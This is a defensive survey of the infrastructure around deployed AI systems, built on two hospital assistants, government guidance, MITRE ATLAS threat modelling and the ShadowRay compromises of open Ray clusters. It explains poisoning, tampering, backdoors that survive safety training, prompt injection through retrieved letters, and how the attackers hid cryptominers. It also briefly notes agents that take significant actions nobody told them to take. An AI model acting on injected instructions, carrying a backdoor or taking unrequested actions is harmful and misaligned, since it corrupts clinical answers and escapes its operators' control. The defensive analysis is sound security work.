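# Securing the infrastructure around deployed AI systems against intrusion, poisoning and tampering

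## What a deployed AI system consists of and how it can be attacked

A deployed AI system is a model in use, together with the servers, software, data stores, pipelines and credentials it depends on. The model itself is a set of weights, the numbers it learned in training, stored in files until a server loads them into memory to run the model. Most of the rest is ordinary computing infrastructure, such as web pages, databases, passwords and downloaded packages. An attacker can start from any of these parts and may gain control of the model's answers without accessing the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also includes the model's standing instructions, its memory, the tools it can call and the people who operate it as parts of the system.

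*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a language-model assistant that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, put inside its electronic patient records. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. The model runs on the hospital's own $400,000 server, which has eight graphics processors (GPUs). In its first five months of general use, 1,028 people used the assistant.

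### One request, from question to reply

When a physician in the emergency department wants a summary of a patient's history, the most common kind of request in the hospital's pilot, they open the assistant from the patient's record. The records system issues an access token, a digital credential that gives access only to the information about this patient that the physician is already allowed to see. The assistant's coordinating software then builds the prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The software includes the date, the physician's name and role, and the patient's allergies, conditions and medications. It also adds as many as 20 documents from the hospital's own files, with a limit of 50,000 characters, and can add the ten most recent letters and reports that other institutions share over Brussels's regional health network. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented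 generation, because the model answers using documents retrieved for the request as well as what it learned in training.

The next component is the gateway, which routes requests from applications to models and holds the keys to model accounts. Saint-Luc uses an open-source gateway, LiteLLM, to enforce usage limits and spread requests over several copies of the inference server, the software that loads the model and answers requests to it. The hospital's inference server is the open-source program vLLM. If the question calls for medical literature, the model can search the hospital's local copy of selected research papers. A second call to the model picks three of the results, and their text is added to the prompt. The physician then receives the reply with a list of its source documents.

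The question has now crossed several trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. A discharge letter from another hospital also crosses one when it enters the prompt. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) traces a prompt through programs that run models on people's own computers and finds that it crosses such boundaries there too. The software may copy the prompt while parsing it, rewrite it with a template, hold it in memory and save it to disk, and protection at one stage is little assurance of protection at the next. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) marked eight trust boundaries in a model hospital assistant and treated every flow across them as a possible route of attack.

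### One update, from training data to server

Unlike a bad prompt, which affects one conversation, a bad update reaches every user at once. The update starts far from the hospital, with the model's developer. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, a developer usually collects text from a wide range of public internet sources, trains a model on it, then adjusts the model with smaller and better sets of examples and with human ratings of its answers. Different organisations often carry out different steps. The result is a set of weight files. A release pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code or training output into a published package or model, makes these files available for download.

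At Saint-Luc, a new model must first pass MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and the hospital's own standard tasks in a test environment. According to Griot and colleagues, designated physicians then use it in real work for a fixed period, and the hospital decides from their feedback whether to give it to everyone or reject it. Staff also record which model version produced each answer. The gateway and the inference server also receive updates, each from a separate open-source project with its own release pipeline.

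These checks measure quality, and MedQA would miss a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, unless an examination question happened to contain that trigger. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), produced by seven security agencies from five countries, therefore also advises operators to inspect an imported model in a secure development zone before it reaches the working network, keep a record of every release, and be ready to return quickly to the last good version. Hashes and digital signatures support this work, although neither proves a file harmless. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so a hospital that has the developer's published hash can tell whether it received the same file. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a particular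 file.

### What can go wrong: confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security specialists sort harm under three heads, and the agencies name all three as the goals of their guidance.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. It can fail without an attacker. In 2023 a bug in ChatGPT's serving system leaked data between users, and *Here is a GIFT* (2026) uses the incident to argue for stricter separation of users' data inside serving software.

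Integrity means that data, code and answers are what the responsible people intended. For a hospital, the worrying case is manipulated clinical guidance, which Nagaraja and Bahsi list first among their attacker's goals. Such manipulation can happen without an error message, as when an assistant leaves a drug allergy out of a summary.

Availability means that the system works when people need it. Saint-Luc's server can handle about two requests a second, well above what routine clinical use requires, but a script could send far more if the gateway's usage limits failed. An attacker can also tie up the system without sending many requests. Vassilev and colleagues describe a short instruction, hidden in a document that the model retrieves, that tells the model to do a long and pointless task before it answers. They also list a fourth aim, getting a model to produce what its owner forbids, which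 concerns the model's refusals more than the infrastructure around it.

### Poisoning, tampering, theft and hostile prompts

Poisoning means planting data that a model will learn from or retrieve, so that it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker need not break into anything, and every program still works as designed. Some training sets, for example, are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that someone may be able to buy lapsed domains on such a list and fill them with new content. A false paper planted in the hospital's literature store would poison retrieval instead of training.

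Tampering is unauthorised change to existing weights, code, settings or instructions. It requires write access, which an attacker might get through a stolen password, a compromised package or an insider. An intruder at Saint-Luc might swap the weight files on the server, add a line to the gateway's code, or edit the standing instructions that precede every prompt.

The terms "poisoning" and "tampering" often overlap. NIST's taxonomy, for example, classifies direct changes to a model's weights as "model poisoning". The distinction matters because the remedies differ. After tampering, a good original still exists somewhere, and comparing hashes can reveal the change. Poisoned training data is usually the original, and a model trained on it will match its recorded hash. Hashes help against poisoning only if someone recorded them before the data was poisoned, as when the publisher of a list of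 web addresses also publishes a hash of each page's content.

Stealing a model's weights changes nothing in the system, so the theft is easy to miss. Saint-Luc would lose little, since anyone can already download Qwen3-235B. It would lose more if it had trained its copy further on patient records, because models can repeat pieces of their training data. A company that keeps its model private also has more to lose. NSA and its partners stress that the weights embody the computing power, data and methods that went into training, so a thief who copies the files gets the benefit of all three.

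A hostile prompt needs no access beyond an ordinary user's. The attacker types something that makes the model misbehave, such as a request that gets it to disclose its standing instructions, and no stored file changes. In the indirect form, a third party hides the instruction in a document or web page that the model later processes. This form overlaps with poisoning and can't be cleanly separated from it, because the attacker plants a document to deliver the hostile prompt that causes the damage. If the planted document contains only false information, such as a wrong dosage, the attack is poisoning alone.

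Real intrusions can combine several kinds of attack. In a simple example from Nagaraja and Bahsi, the attacker first gains access to the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then uses a hostile prompt to extract patient records. Better login checks would stop this attack, as would a model that refused the hostile prompt.

### The basic safeguards, and a second hospital

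University Hospital Bonn took a more defensive approach to much the same task. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) describe a service that runs openly available models with vLLM and is now open to more than 10,000 employees. They start from the observation that keeping a model on local hardware does not by itself protect data, because the software around it may be faulty, badly configured or compromised before the hospital receives it.

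Each component at Bonn runs in a container, a packaged program isolated from the others by the operating system kernel they all share. The main alternative is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own kernel and is isolated by a program called a hypervisor. Bonn also divides its network into three zones. The first accepts connections from the hospital's intranet, and the second holds the model and has no route to the outside. An optional third uses an outbound allow list, a rule that blocks every outgoing connection except those to named destinations, in this case internal addresses such as the one that checks staff logins.

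The design follows two principles. Least privilege means that each person and program gets only the access its job requires; Saint-Luc's access token is another example. Zero trust means building as though an intruder may already be inside, so a request isn't trusted just because it comes from the internal network. The Bonn team applies this to malicious weights. It assumes that a model file could run hidden code, rather than relying on detecting bad files, and blocks the routes by which that code could send data out. If a forbidden route opens anyway, the system shuts the containers down.

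The system passed all its automated tests, and its monitoring recorded no breach of the network boundaries during a week-long pilot with 22 radiologists. This is good evidence that the rules were in force, but it shows little about how well they would hold against a skilled intruder. Blocking outbound traffic also mainly protects confidentiality, since a poisoned document would distort answers just as much inside a sealed network.

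Neither hospital has an air gap between its system and less trusted networks. The glossary of the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) defines an air gap as having no physical connection and no automated logical connection between two systems, so data crosses only when a person moves it. Saint-Luc's core pipeline needs no outbound internet access, which is a much weaker condition because the assistant still exchanges data with the regional health network and with a private Microsoft cloud that stores the hospital's procedures.

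### What ordinary security covers, and what is new

NSA and its partners write that "models are software", and most of their advice would suit any important server: install updates, require strong logins, encrypt stored files and monitor the network. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, lists common faults that are just as familiar, such as inference servers with no login and configuration files that expose an organisation's keys to anyone who requests them. The report adds that the usual scanning tools lag behind, because many AI programs are too new to appear in the scanners' databases and some number their versions so irregularly that a scanner cannot tell whether a known flaw affects them.

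Three things do not carry over so well. One is that nobody can read altered weights the way a programmer can compare two versions of a gateway's source code, find the added line and often see what it does. Comparing two versions of Qwen3-235B shows which of some 235 billion numbers differ, but almost nothing about the resulting behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoors can survive both safety training and further training by the downstream user. Researchers are working on ways to detect backdoors from a model's internal workings, but the taxonomy's more immediate advice is to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application so that bad output does limited harm.

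Data can also act as instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented. Programmers can send a database its commands and its data separately, so that it never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from instructions and documents alike. Marking the documents as data, or training the model to prioritize its instructions, makes an attack harder but still possible, and David C expects that there may never be a complete fix. The post recommends that a model processing someone's text have only the privileges that person would have.

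Nowak and colleagues suggest that software which draws only on internal clinical databases runs less risk of this because it handles trusted data. The risk is probably lower, but Saint-Luc's prompts include letters written at other institutions, and a hospital cannot vouch for every line of those. The damage is limited because the assistant only informs and drafts. A hidden instruction could distort a summary, but a physician would still decide how to act on it.

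The last difference is the gateway, which brings together connections that used to be separate. Organisations that buy access to several companies' models often send all their requests through one gateway, so that each application needs only a single connection. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) notes that the encryption between application and gateway usually ends at the gateway, so whoever operates it can read prompts, credentials and replies. An intruder who takes over the gateway can read them too, and also gains the keys to every model account behind it. Yang and colleagues warn that a compromised gateway library puts malicious code in the path of every request. Saint-Luc's gateway distributes requests among the hospital's own copies of one model, so its keys would give access to less than most gateways' keys, but every prompt that passes through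 it contains a patient's record.

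## Building a threat model from government guidance and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue

A hospital like Saint-Luc cannot guard its gateway, documents, weights and passwords equally well, so someone has to decide what to protect first. Security teams usually do this with a threat model, a written account of what they want to protect, from whom, how those people might attack and what will stop them. For a deployed AI system, much of the raw material comes from two public sources: government guidance, which is mostly a list of safeguards, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks. Each hospital still has to work out which attack it should worry about most, which is the harder part of the work.

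### The joint guidance of April 2024

NSA and six partner agencies wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations, such as Saint-Luc, that take an AI system someone else developed and run it on their own premises or in a private cloud. The guidance is particularly meant for valuable systems that face capable attackers. It is not meant for organisations that only use an AI service run by another company, such as a clinic whose doctors log in to a commercial chatbot.

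The agencies tell these organisations to require a threat model from the system's primary developer, and to use it when they choose safeguards and plan for attacks. This is good advice for a buyer with a contract to sign, but it is harder to follow at Saint-Luc, which assembled its assistant from Alibaba's model and open-source programs by other groups. None of those developers knows about the Brussels health network or the hospital's literature store, and a threat model for Qwen3-235B alone would leave out the gateway. The hospital is in effect the primary developer of its assistant, so it has to write the threat model itself.

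The recommended safeguards fall into three groups, one of which covers the environment around the model. The agencies want the person responsible for the organisation's overall security to be responsible for the AI system's security too, so that the AI project isn't managed in isolation. They also recommend cataloguing trusted data sources, running models inside containers or virtual machines, and using firewalls that allow only listed connections. For access to weights, they advise requiring approval from two different people.

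Another group protects the system while it runs. Staff should check the origin of every file, test the model after each change, log inputs and outputs, and watch for users who try to extract data through repeated questions. The last group covers people and routine: separate administrator accounts with stronger logins, outside experts who try to break in before launch, backups that nobody can alter, and reliable deletion of old models and keys.

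Nearly all of this advice is sensible, but there is far too much to do at once. The agencies accept that some measures won't suit every organisation and ask readers to adapt them to their own threats. Two-person approval, for example, hinders theft at a company with secret weights. Saint-Luc's weights are public, so there it would protect only against tampering, and comparing hashes would catch much of that with less effort.

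### What has followed by late 2026

Most of what US agencies have published since is either unfinished or about agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions instead of only answering. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, so an "SI system" in the newer documents may be an ordinary chatbot.

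NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the unfinished project that matters most to a hospital. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection from it for one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five cases: language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive models in January 2026, which NIST (2026) intends to fold into two numbered reports. The project's page, last updated on 20 October 2026, listed no full draft of any overlay, and only the concept paper for assistants like Saint-Luc's.

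The Cyber AI Profile is also still a draft. The draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing the parts of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on the text in April and May. The project is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, and its listed status is "Reviewing Comments".

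Guidance on agents has moved faster. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it issued with NSA and agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The 30-page document is complete and, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), is the first cybersecurity guidance from the five countries specifically about agents. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December.

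In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, but think it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. It covers agents that take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take, a risk that a threat model listing only hostile people would miss.

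For an organisation whose assistant can do little on its own, the 2024 guidance therefore remains the main finished text, alongside the May 2025 joint advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from.

### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023) bases the entries on real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams.

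The catalogue follows a scheme known in security as tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as keeping a foothold in the system. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, such as planting poisoned data. A procedure is a specific way of carrying out the technique, such as planting a forged referral letter that a hospital's AI assistant keeps retrieving for months. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are safeguards against particular techniques, and case studies, which follow an attack from one technique to the next. In one case study, an attack on a tax authority's face-recognition system caused losses of more than $77 million.

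The data file for version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics. The training company EC-Council counts 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies, but doesn't name a version. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, the narrower variants of a technique, because MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for the September 2025 release. These counts go out of date quickly, as *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project with industry, and a switch to monthly releases.

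Each technique has a grade for the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means researchers have made it work in an academic setting, "Demonstrated" means a security team has made it work against a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter that sorts techniques by grade, a reasonable way to shorten a long list.

The grade records whether somebody has documented a technique in use, not how likely attackers are to use it. MITRE gives "Realized" to collecting public models, data and software that resemble the target's. It gives only "Feasible" to reading the technical blogs that a target's own researchers publish, although anyone can do this with a browser and attackers presumably do. A defender who hid everything below "Realized" would therefore exclude some of the easiest techniques along with the exotic ones.

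ATLAS also covers only part of what an intruder at a hospital would do. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older and larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and describes the two as complementary. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics have a direct counterpart there, including Initial Access, Credential Access and Exfiltration (the theft of data from a network).

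Two ATLAS tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart in ATT&CK. An attacker can gain AI Model Access just by using a product that contains a model. AI Attack Staging is preparation for an attack on a particular model, such as training a stand-in copy to practise on. MITRE notes that some of this preparation is hard to counter because attackers can do it offline.

ATT&CK is the main catalogue for attacks such as the theft of an administrator's password, even when the administrator manages a language model. A hospital that used only ATLAS would plan carefully for unusual attacks but too little for common ones.

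### Whether ATLAS neglects groups of agents

The best-known complaint about the catalogue's coverage comes from the network company Cisco. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares several frameworks in a table and marks ATLAS "No" for systems of multiple agents and their tools. Cisco's own framework receives "Yes" in all seven rows of the table, so the verdict on ATLAS is worth checking.

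*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. It counts the exploitation of trust between agents among the areas that ATLAS covers best, and also finds strong coverage of hostile prompts that spread from one agent to another. The timing also weakens Cisco's conclusion, because MITRE added techniques for agents, developed with the security company Zenity, in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report. MITRE has since added more agent techniques. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to find the techniques that attackers depend on most.

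Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenClaw is only one agent, and Cisco's row combines agents that use tools with groups of agents that work together, although a catalogue could cover one subject well and the other badly. The newest ATLAS file also has an "Agentic AI" label, but MITRE attaches it even to the collection of public datasets, which has little to do with agents, so counting labels would exaggerate the coverage of agents.

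So the flat "No" was too harsh in December 2025 and is wrong now. It is less clear how well ATLAS covers some of the subtler arrangements that Chang and colleagues describe, such as several agents that share a memory or make decisions jointly. An organisation that runs such systems should probably also compare its list of threats with NIST's November draft. The dispute makes almost no practical difference for an assistant that retrieves documents and writes summaries.

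### Choosing which attackers to plan for

Someone has to decide which attackers the defences should withstand, or the list of techniques can grow without limit. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research institute RAND, offers a scale for this decision that sorts attacks into five classes by the attackers' skill, time and money.

| Class | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
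|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

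Each of the five security levels corresponds to one of the five attack classes. A system at level three would probably stop attacks of class three or below, but not those of class four.

The RAND team designed its security levels to prevent a single harm, the theft of secret weights from the most advanced AI companies, so they fit poorly for a hospital whose model has public weights. The attacker classes are more useful. A hospital can reasonably plan for class three, because criminal groups make money from patient records and ransoms, and because insiders already have passwords. It can't expect to stop class five. In 2024 the RAND team thought that even AI companies could not yet do so, and that they would need help from governments. A hospital should state this limit in its threat model. Managers will be uncomfortable signing that statement, but it stops the team from buying expensive measures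 that make sense only against a determined state.

The classes have probably shifted since 2024. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents to automate stages of an attack, with targets including US government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA finds that the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but don't change their techniques. If so, an attacker with $10,000 can do more now than when RAND drew up its scale, and a hospital that settled on class two in 2024 has reason to reconsider that choice.

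### A hospital example with invented numbers

This example uses a hypothetical hospital whose assistant has the same main parts as Saint-Luc's. The probabilities, costs and savings below are invented, and only the method applies to a real case.

The hospital's team begins with a drawing of the system and marks the trust boundaries. Five stand out:

- physicians' questions enter the coordinating software
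- letters from other institutions enter the prompt
- prompts pass through the gateway to the inference server
- new software and weights arrive from outside developers
- administrators' commands reach the servers

At each boundary, the team asks who controls the incoming material and what the receiving program will do with it. For example, a retrieved letter may contain a hidden instruction to the model, and the server will run any gateway update that an administrator installs.

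Next the team lists its assets. The most valuable are the patient records, followed by others such as the gateway's keys. The accuracy of the answers is also an asset, even though nobody can steal it, and so is the assistant's availability during a busy night in the emergency department. The model's weights are already public, so the team needs to protect them from tampering but doesn't need to keep them secret.

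The team can now go through ATLAS and ATT&CK boundary by boundary and keep the techniques that fit. For incoming software, it finds AI Supply Chain Compromise, which would include a malicious release of the gateway. The attacker gets in through a routine update, runs code on the hospital's server, collects the keys and sends prompts to an outside machine. This succeeds if new releases go straight from the developer to the working server. A waiting period before installation would give others time to notice the bad release, and an outbound allow list would block the last step even if the earlier ones had succeeded.

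For incoming letters, the team finds RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) Poisoning in the catalogue. The attacker only has to get a document into the regional health network, perhaps through a small practice with weak passwords. A firewall won't stop the letter because it arrives by the approved route, and an air gap would also block genuine letters. A better safeguard is a program that compares the allergies and doses in each summary with the structured fields of the patient's record and warns the physician when they differ.

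The team then scores each risk by its expected annual loss, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year multiplied by its cost.

| Risk | Chance in a year (invented) | Cost if it happens (invented) | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway breach | 5% | $4 million | $200,000 |
| Poisoned documents | 20% | $300,000 | $60,000 |

Poisoned documents are four times as likely, yet the gateway breach scores more than three times as high.

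To choose controls, the team looks up the mitigations that ATLAS lists for each technique. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* mentions a companion report, SAFE-AI, that links ATLAS threats to the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so a team that already uses the catalogue can start from it. Suppose the hospital pays an engineer $30,000 a year to examine every gateway update on a test server, and this halves the chance of a breach. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $100,000, which leaves the hospital $70,000 better off after paying for the control.

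Each additional control saves less. A second control that costs the same and halves the remaining risk saves $50,000. A third saves $25,000, which is less than it costs. These figures also assume that the controls don't share a weakness. If one stolen administrator password defeats all three, the second and third are worth much less than calculated.

Now suppose that the true chance of a gateway breach is 1% a year. The expected loss is then $40,000, the engineer's work saves $20,000, and the hospital loses $10,000 a year by paying for it. The break-even chance *p* follows from setting the saving equal to the price:

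*p* × $4,000,000 × ½ = $30,000, so *p* = 1.5%

With these numbers, the order of the two risks also reverses at 1.5%, since 1.5% of $4 million is $60,000. The team therefore only needs to know whether the true figure is above or below 1.5%, which is still hard to judge but easier than establishing whether 5% is exactly right.

The results go into a risk register, a table of risks, scores, controls and owners. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, recommends that organisations combine their technology risk registers into one profile for senior management. Managers will then weigh the gateway against all the hospital's other risks when they allocate money, and its $200,000 figure will look as reliable as figures based on decades of records.

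### What the scores are worth

The $200,000 figure is unreliable because nobody has the data to support the 5% annual chance of a breach. A year without a breach is almost no evidence, since it would happen 95% of the time if the annual chance were 5% and 99% of the time if it were 1%. To rule out an annual chance of 1.5% or more with the customary 95% confidence, a hospital would need about 200 years without a breach, because 0.985^200 is roughly 0.05.

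Hospitals could pool their experience, but they still lack the means to do so. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports the findings of a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. Even with good sharing, 200 hospitals that use the same gateway would not provide 200 independent observations, because one malicious release can reach all of them. Attackers compromised the LiteLLM gateway twice in 2026. If none of the 200 hospitals has an incident in a given year, that may show little more than that the gateway's developers had none.

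ATLAS can't provide a yearly rate of attacks or a typical cost. Its 57 case studies are researchers' demonstrations and attacks that someone noticed, understood and chose to report, and it doesn't count the systems that nobody attacked. A single loss of $77 million would also dominate any average cost.

The limited data available also go out of date. If CISA is right that AI tools let attackers use the same techniques on more targets, then last year's estimates of the probability of an attack are too low, though the catalogue from that year is still a good guide to how an attack will proceed.

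Expected loss would have limits even with perfect data. The $200,000 figure is an average; in most years the hospital pays nothing, and in a bad year it pays $4 million. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is about 40%. If a $4 million loss would close a ward, the hospital may reasonably spend more than the average suggests to avoid it, much as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to get back. The $300,000 for poisoned documents might cover an investigation and a legal claim, but the most important harm is to a patient who gets a drug they are allergic to. A hospital may prefer to set a limit on that risk and spend whatever it takes to stay below it.

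A team that drops the numbers and works down the agencies' list of safeguards is still estimating risks, but the estimates are hidden. If it spends its first $30,000 on two-person approval for public weights, it has in effect judged tampering with those weights to be a more pressing risk than a bad gateway release, without writing down a reason. If it writes down a figure of 5%, a colleague can at least dispute it.

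A range reflects the team's uncertainty better than a single figure, and here it also makes the decision clearer. Suppose the team thinks the chance of a gateway breach is between 1% and 10%. If it pays for the engineer and the true chance is 1%, it wastes $10,000 a year. If it does not pay and the true chance is 10%, it misses a net saving of $170,000 a year. The team should therefore pay unless it has strong grounds to favour the bottom of the range. The same method can also give a reason not to buy a control. If the engineer cost $150,000 a year, the break-even chance would be 7.5%, and most of the range would lie below it.

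Some of the other inputs are easier to test than the chance of an attack. The hospital can hire outsiders to send a harmless altered update through the review and see whether the engineer catches it. This would test the assumption that the review halves the risk, though not how often real attackers will try. If the chance of a breach is 5%, the review pays for itself once it prevents 15% of breaches, so even a rough trial could show whether it is effective enough to justify its cost.

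## AI servers left open to the internet and the attacks on Ray clusters

Many AI servers have been open to anyone on the internet, who could connect to them and use them without a password. The best-documented case involves Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines, which Anyscale develops.

Machines that run Ray together form a cluster. Users control it through a dashboard and a job interface, which takes a program and runs it on the cluster's machines. Before November 2025, this interface had no way to check who had sent a program. Anyone who could reach it over the network could run any command, and on many clusters those commands ran with full administrator rights. Anyscale had deliberately left out a login. In its documentation, it told operators to provide their own security outside the cluster, usually with a firewall that rejected connections from strangers.

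### The attacks disclosed in 2024

In late 2023 the security company Bishop Fox (2023) and two other groups reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, the missing login, is CVE-2023-48022 in the public CVE list of known security flaws and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described hundreds of clusters that attackers had taken over, in fields including education, medicine and video analysis. The attackers used a flaw that Oligo named ShadowRay. They sent a job to an open interface, and the cluster ran it. Many installed cryptocurrency miners, programs that use a machine's processors to earn digital money. Ray clusters suit mining well because they often have graphics processors, and renting one such machine from Amazon could cost $858,480 a year at the time. Some attackers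 also set up connections that gave them lasting control.

It is less clear what the attackers took. Job histories show that they copied scrambled passwords from some machines. Oligo also found database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A thief could use a Hugging Face token to replace a company's published model and so reach everyone who downloads it. Oligo describes this as a possibility but reports no case of it.

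The report's figure of almost a billion dollars is an estimate of what the affected machines and computing power were worth, and the victims' losses were probably far smaller. The claim that the attacks had gone on for at least seven months rests on an internet address that had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, but the first miner Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024.

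### The wave of 2025

The second wave of attacks came through the same open interface. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo attribute it to new attackers who may have started in September 2024. These attackers sent small test jobs across the internet, and any machine that ran one reported back to them. They then used Ray's scheduler to start their programs on every machine in a cluster. Compromised clusters searched for further victims, so the campaign could spread by itself.

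The attackers again mined cryptocurrency, but took more trouble to hide it. They used only about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. In one case Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors at 0% use while 23.9 GB of their memory was full, a mismatch that an alert operator could have spotted. The attackers also took the password to a company's production database and used compromised machines to flood other websites with traffic. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers could reach 240 GB of source code, models and datasets through one compromised server, but don't show that anyone copied the data.

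Closing the attackers' accounts had little effect. On 5 November 2025, GitLab, a code-sharing site, removed the account they used to distribute their programs. By 10 November they were using its competitor GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. The victims' job interfaces stayed open throughout.

Lumelsky and Elbaz, of Oligo, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. The count includes decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo confirmed that some of the servers were vulnerable or compromised but did not say how many, so the total is not the number of victims, though it is sometimes mistaken for it. Oligo also sells software that detects such intrusions, which gives it a reason to stress the scale. Its account of the campaign is better supported because it includes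 the attackers' programs and job records.

### A vulnerability or a misuse?

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale wrote that the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". A vulnerability normally gives someone a power they are not supposed to have. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit, so in Anyscale's view anyone who can reach the job interface is meant to have that power, and operators must keep strangers out. Anyscale also feared that a login would give operators false confidence and make them careless about the firewall. It accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add a login as an extra layer of security in a future version.

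Oligo replied, in effect, that operators did not know they had this task. Industry experts it spoke to had never heard of the job interface. Some Ray installation templates made the dashboard listen on every network connection and forwarded outside traffic to it. The CVE list marked the flaw as "disputed", a label that leaves the dispute unresolved, and many security scanners skip disputed entries. An operator could therefore install every update, run a scanner, see no warning and still have an open cluster.

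Anyscale's definition is coherent, but its design depended on operators reading and following the documentation, and many did not. The worry about false confidence is also reasonable, but for an operator who had already left the firewall open, even a mediocre login would have been better than none.

Vulnerability databases have largely followed the developer's definition of a vulnerability. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck registered a new flaw because Ray's recently added login was off by default. The CVE programme rejected it because it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and because it conflicted with the 2023 entry, according to *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) in the US National Vulnerability Database. The 2023 entry still stands, but OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the version in Google's database of open-source flaws, was still marked "disputed"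 after an update in October 2026.

Anyscale nevertheless added a login to Ray. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced it on 21 November 2025, three days after the ShadowRay 2.0 report, and called it a missing layer in Ray's security. With the login on, every request must carry a token, which is a shared secret. Version 2.52.0 included the login five days later, but operators had to switch it on. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. According to the documentation for Ray's development version, from 2.61 a cluster's main machine gives an error instead of starting if it has no token, unless the operator has explicitly disabled the login.

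### How many AI servers are open

Ray is one of many programs that people leave open to the internet. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) cites a study of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services as evidence of a "widespread absence of authentication", though the original study's results are more uneven.

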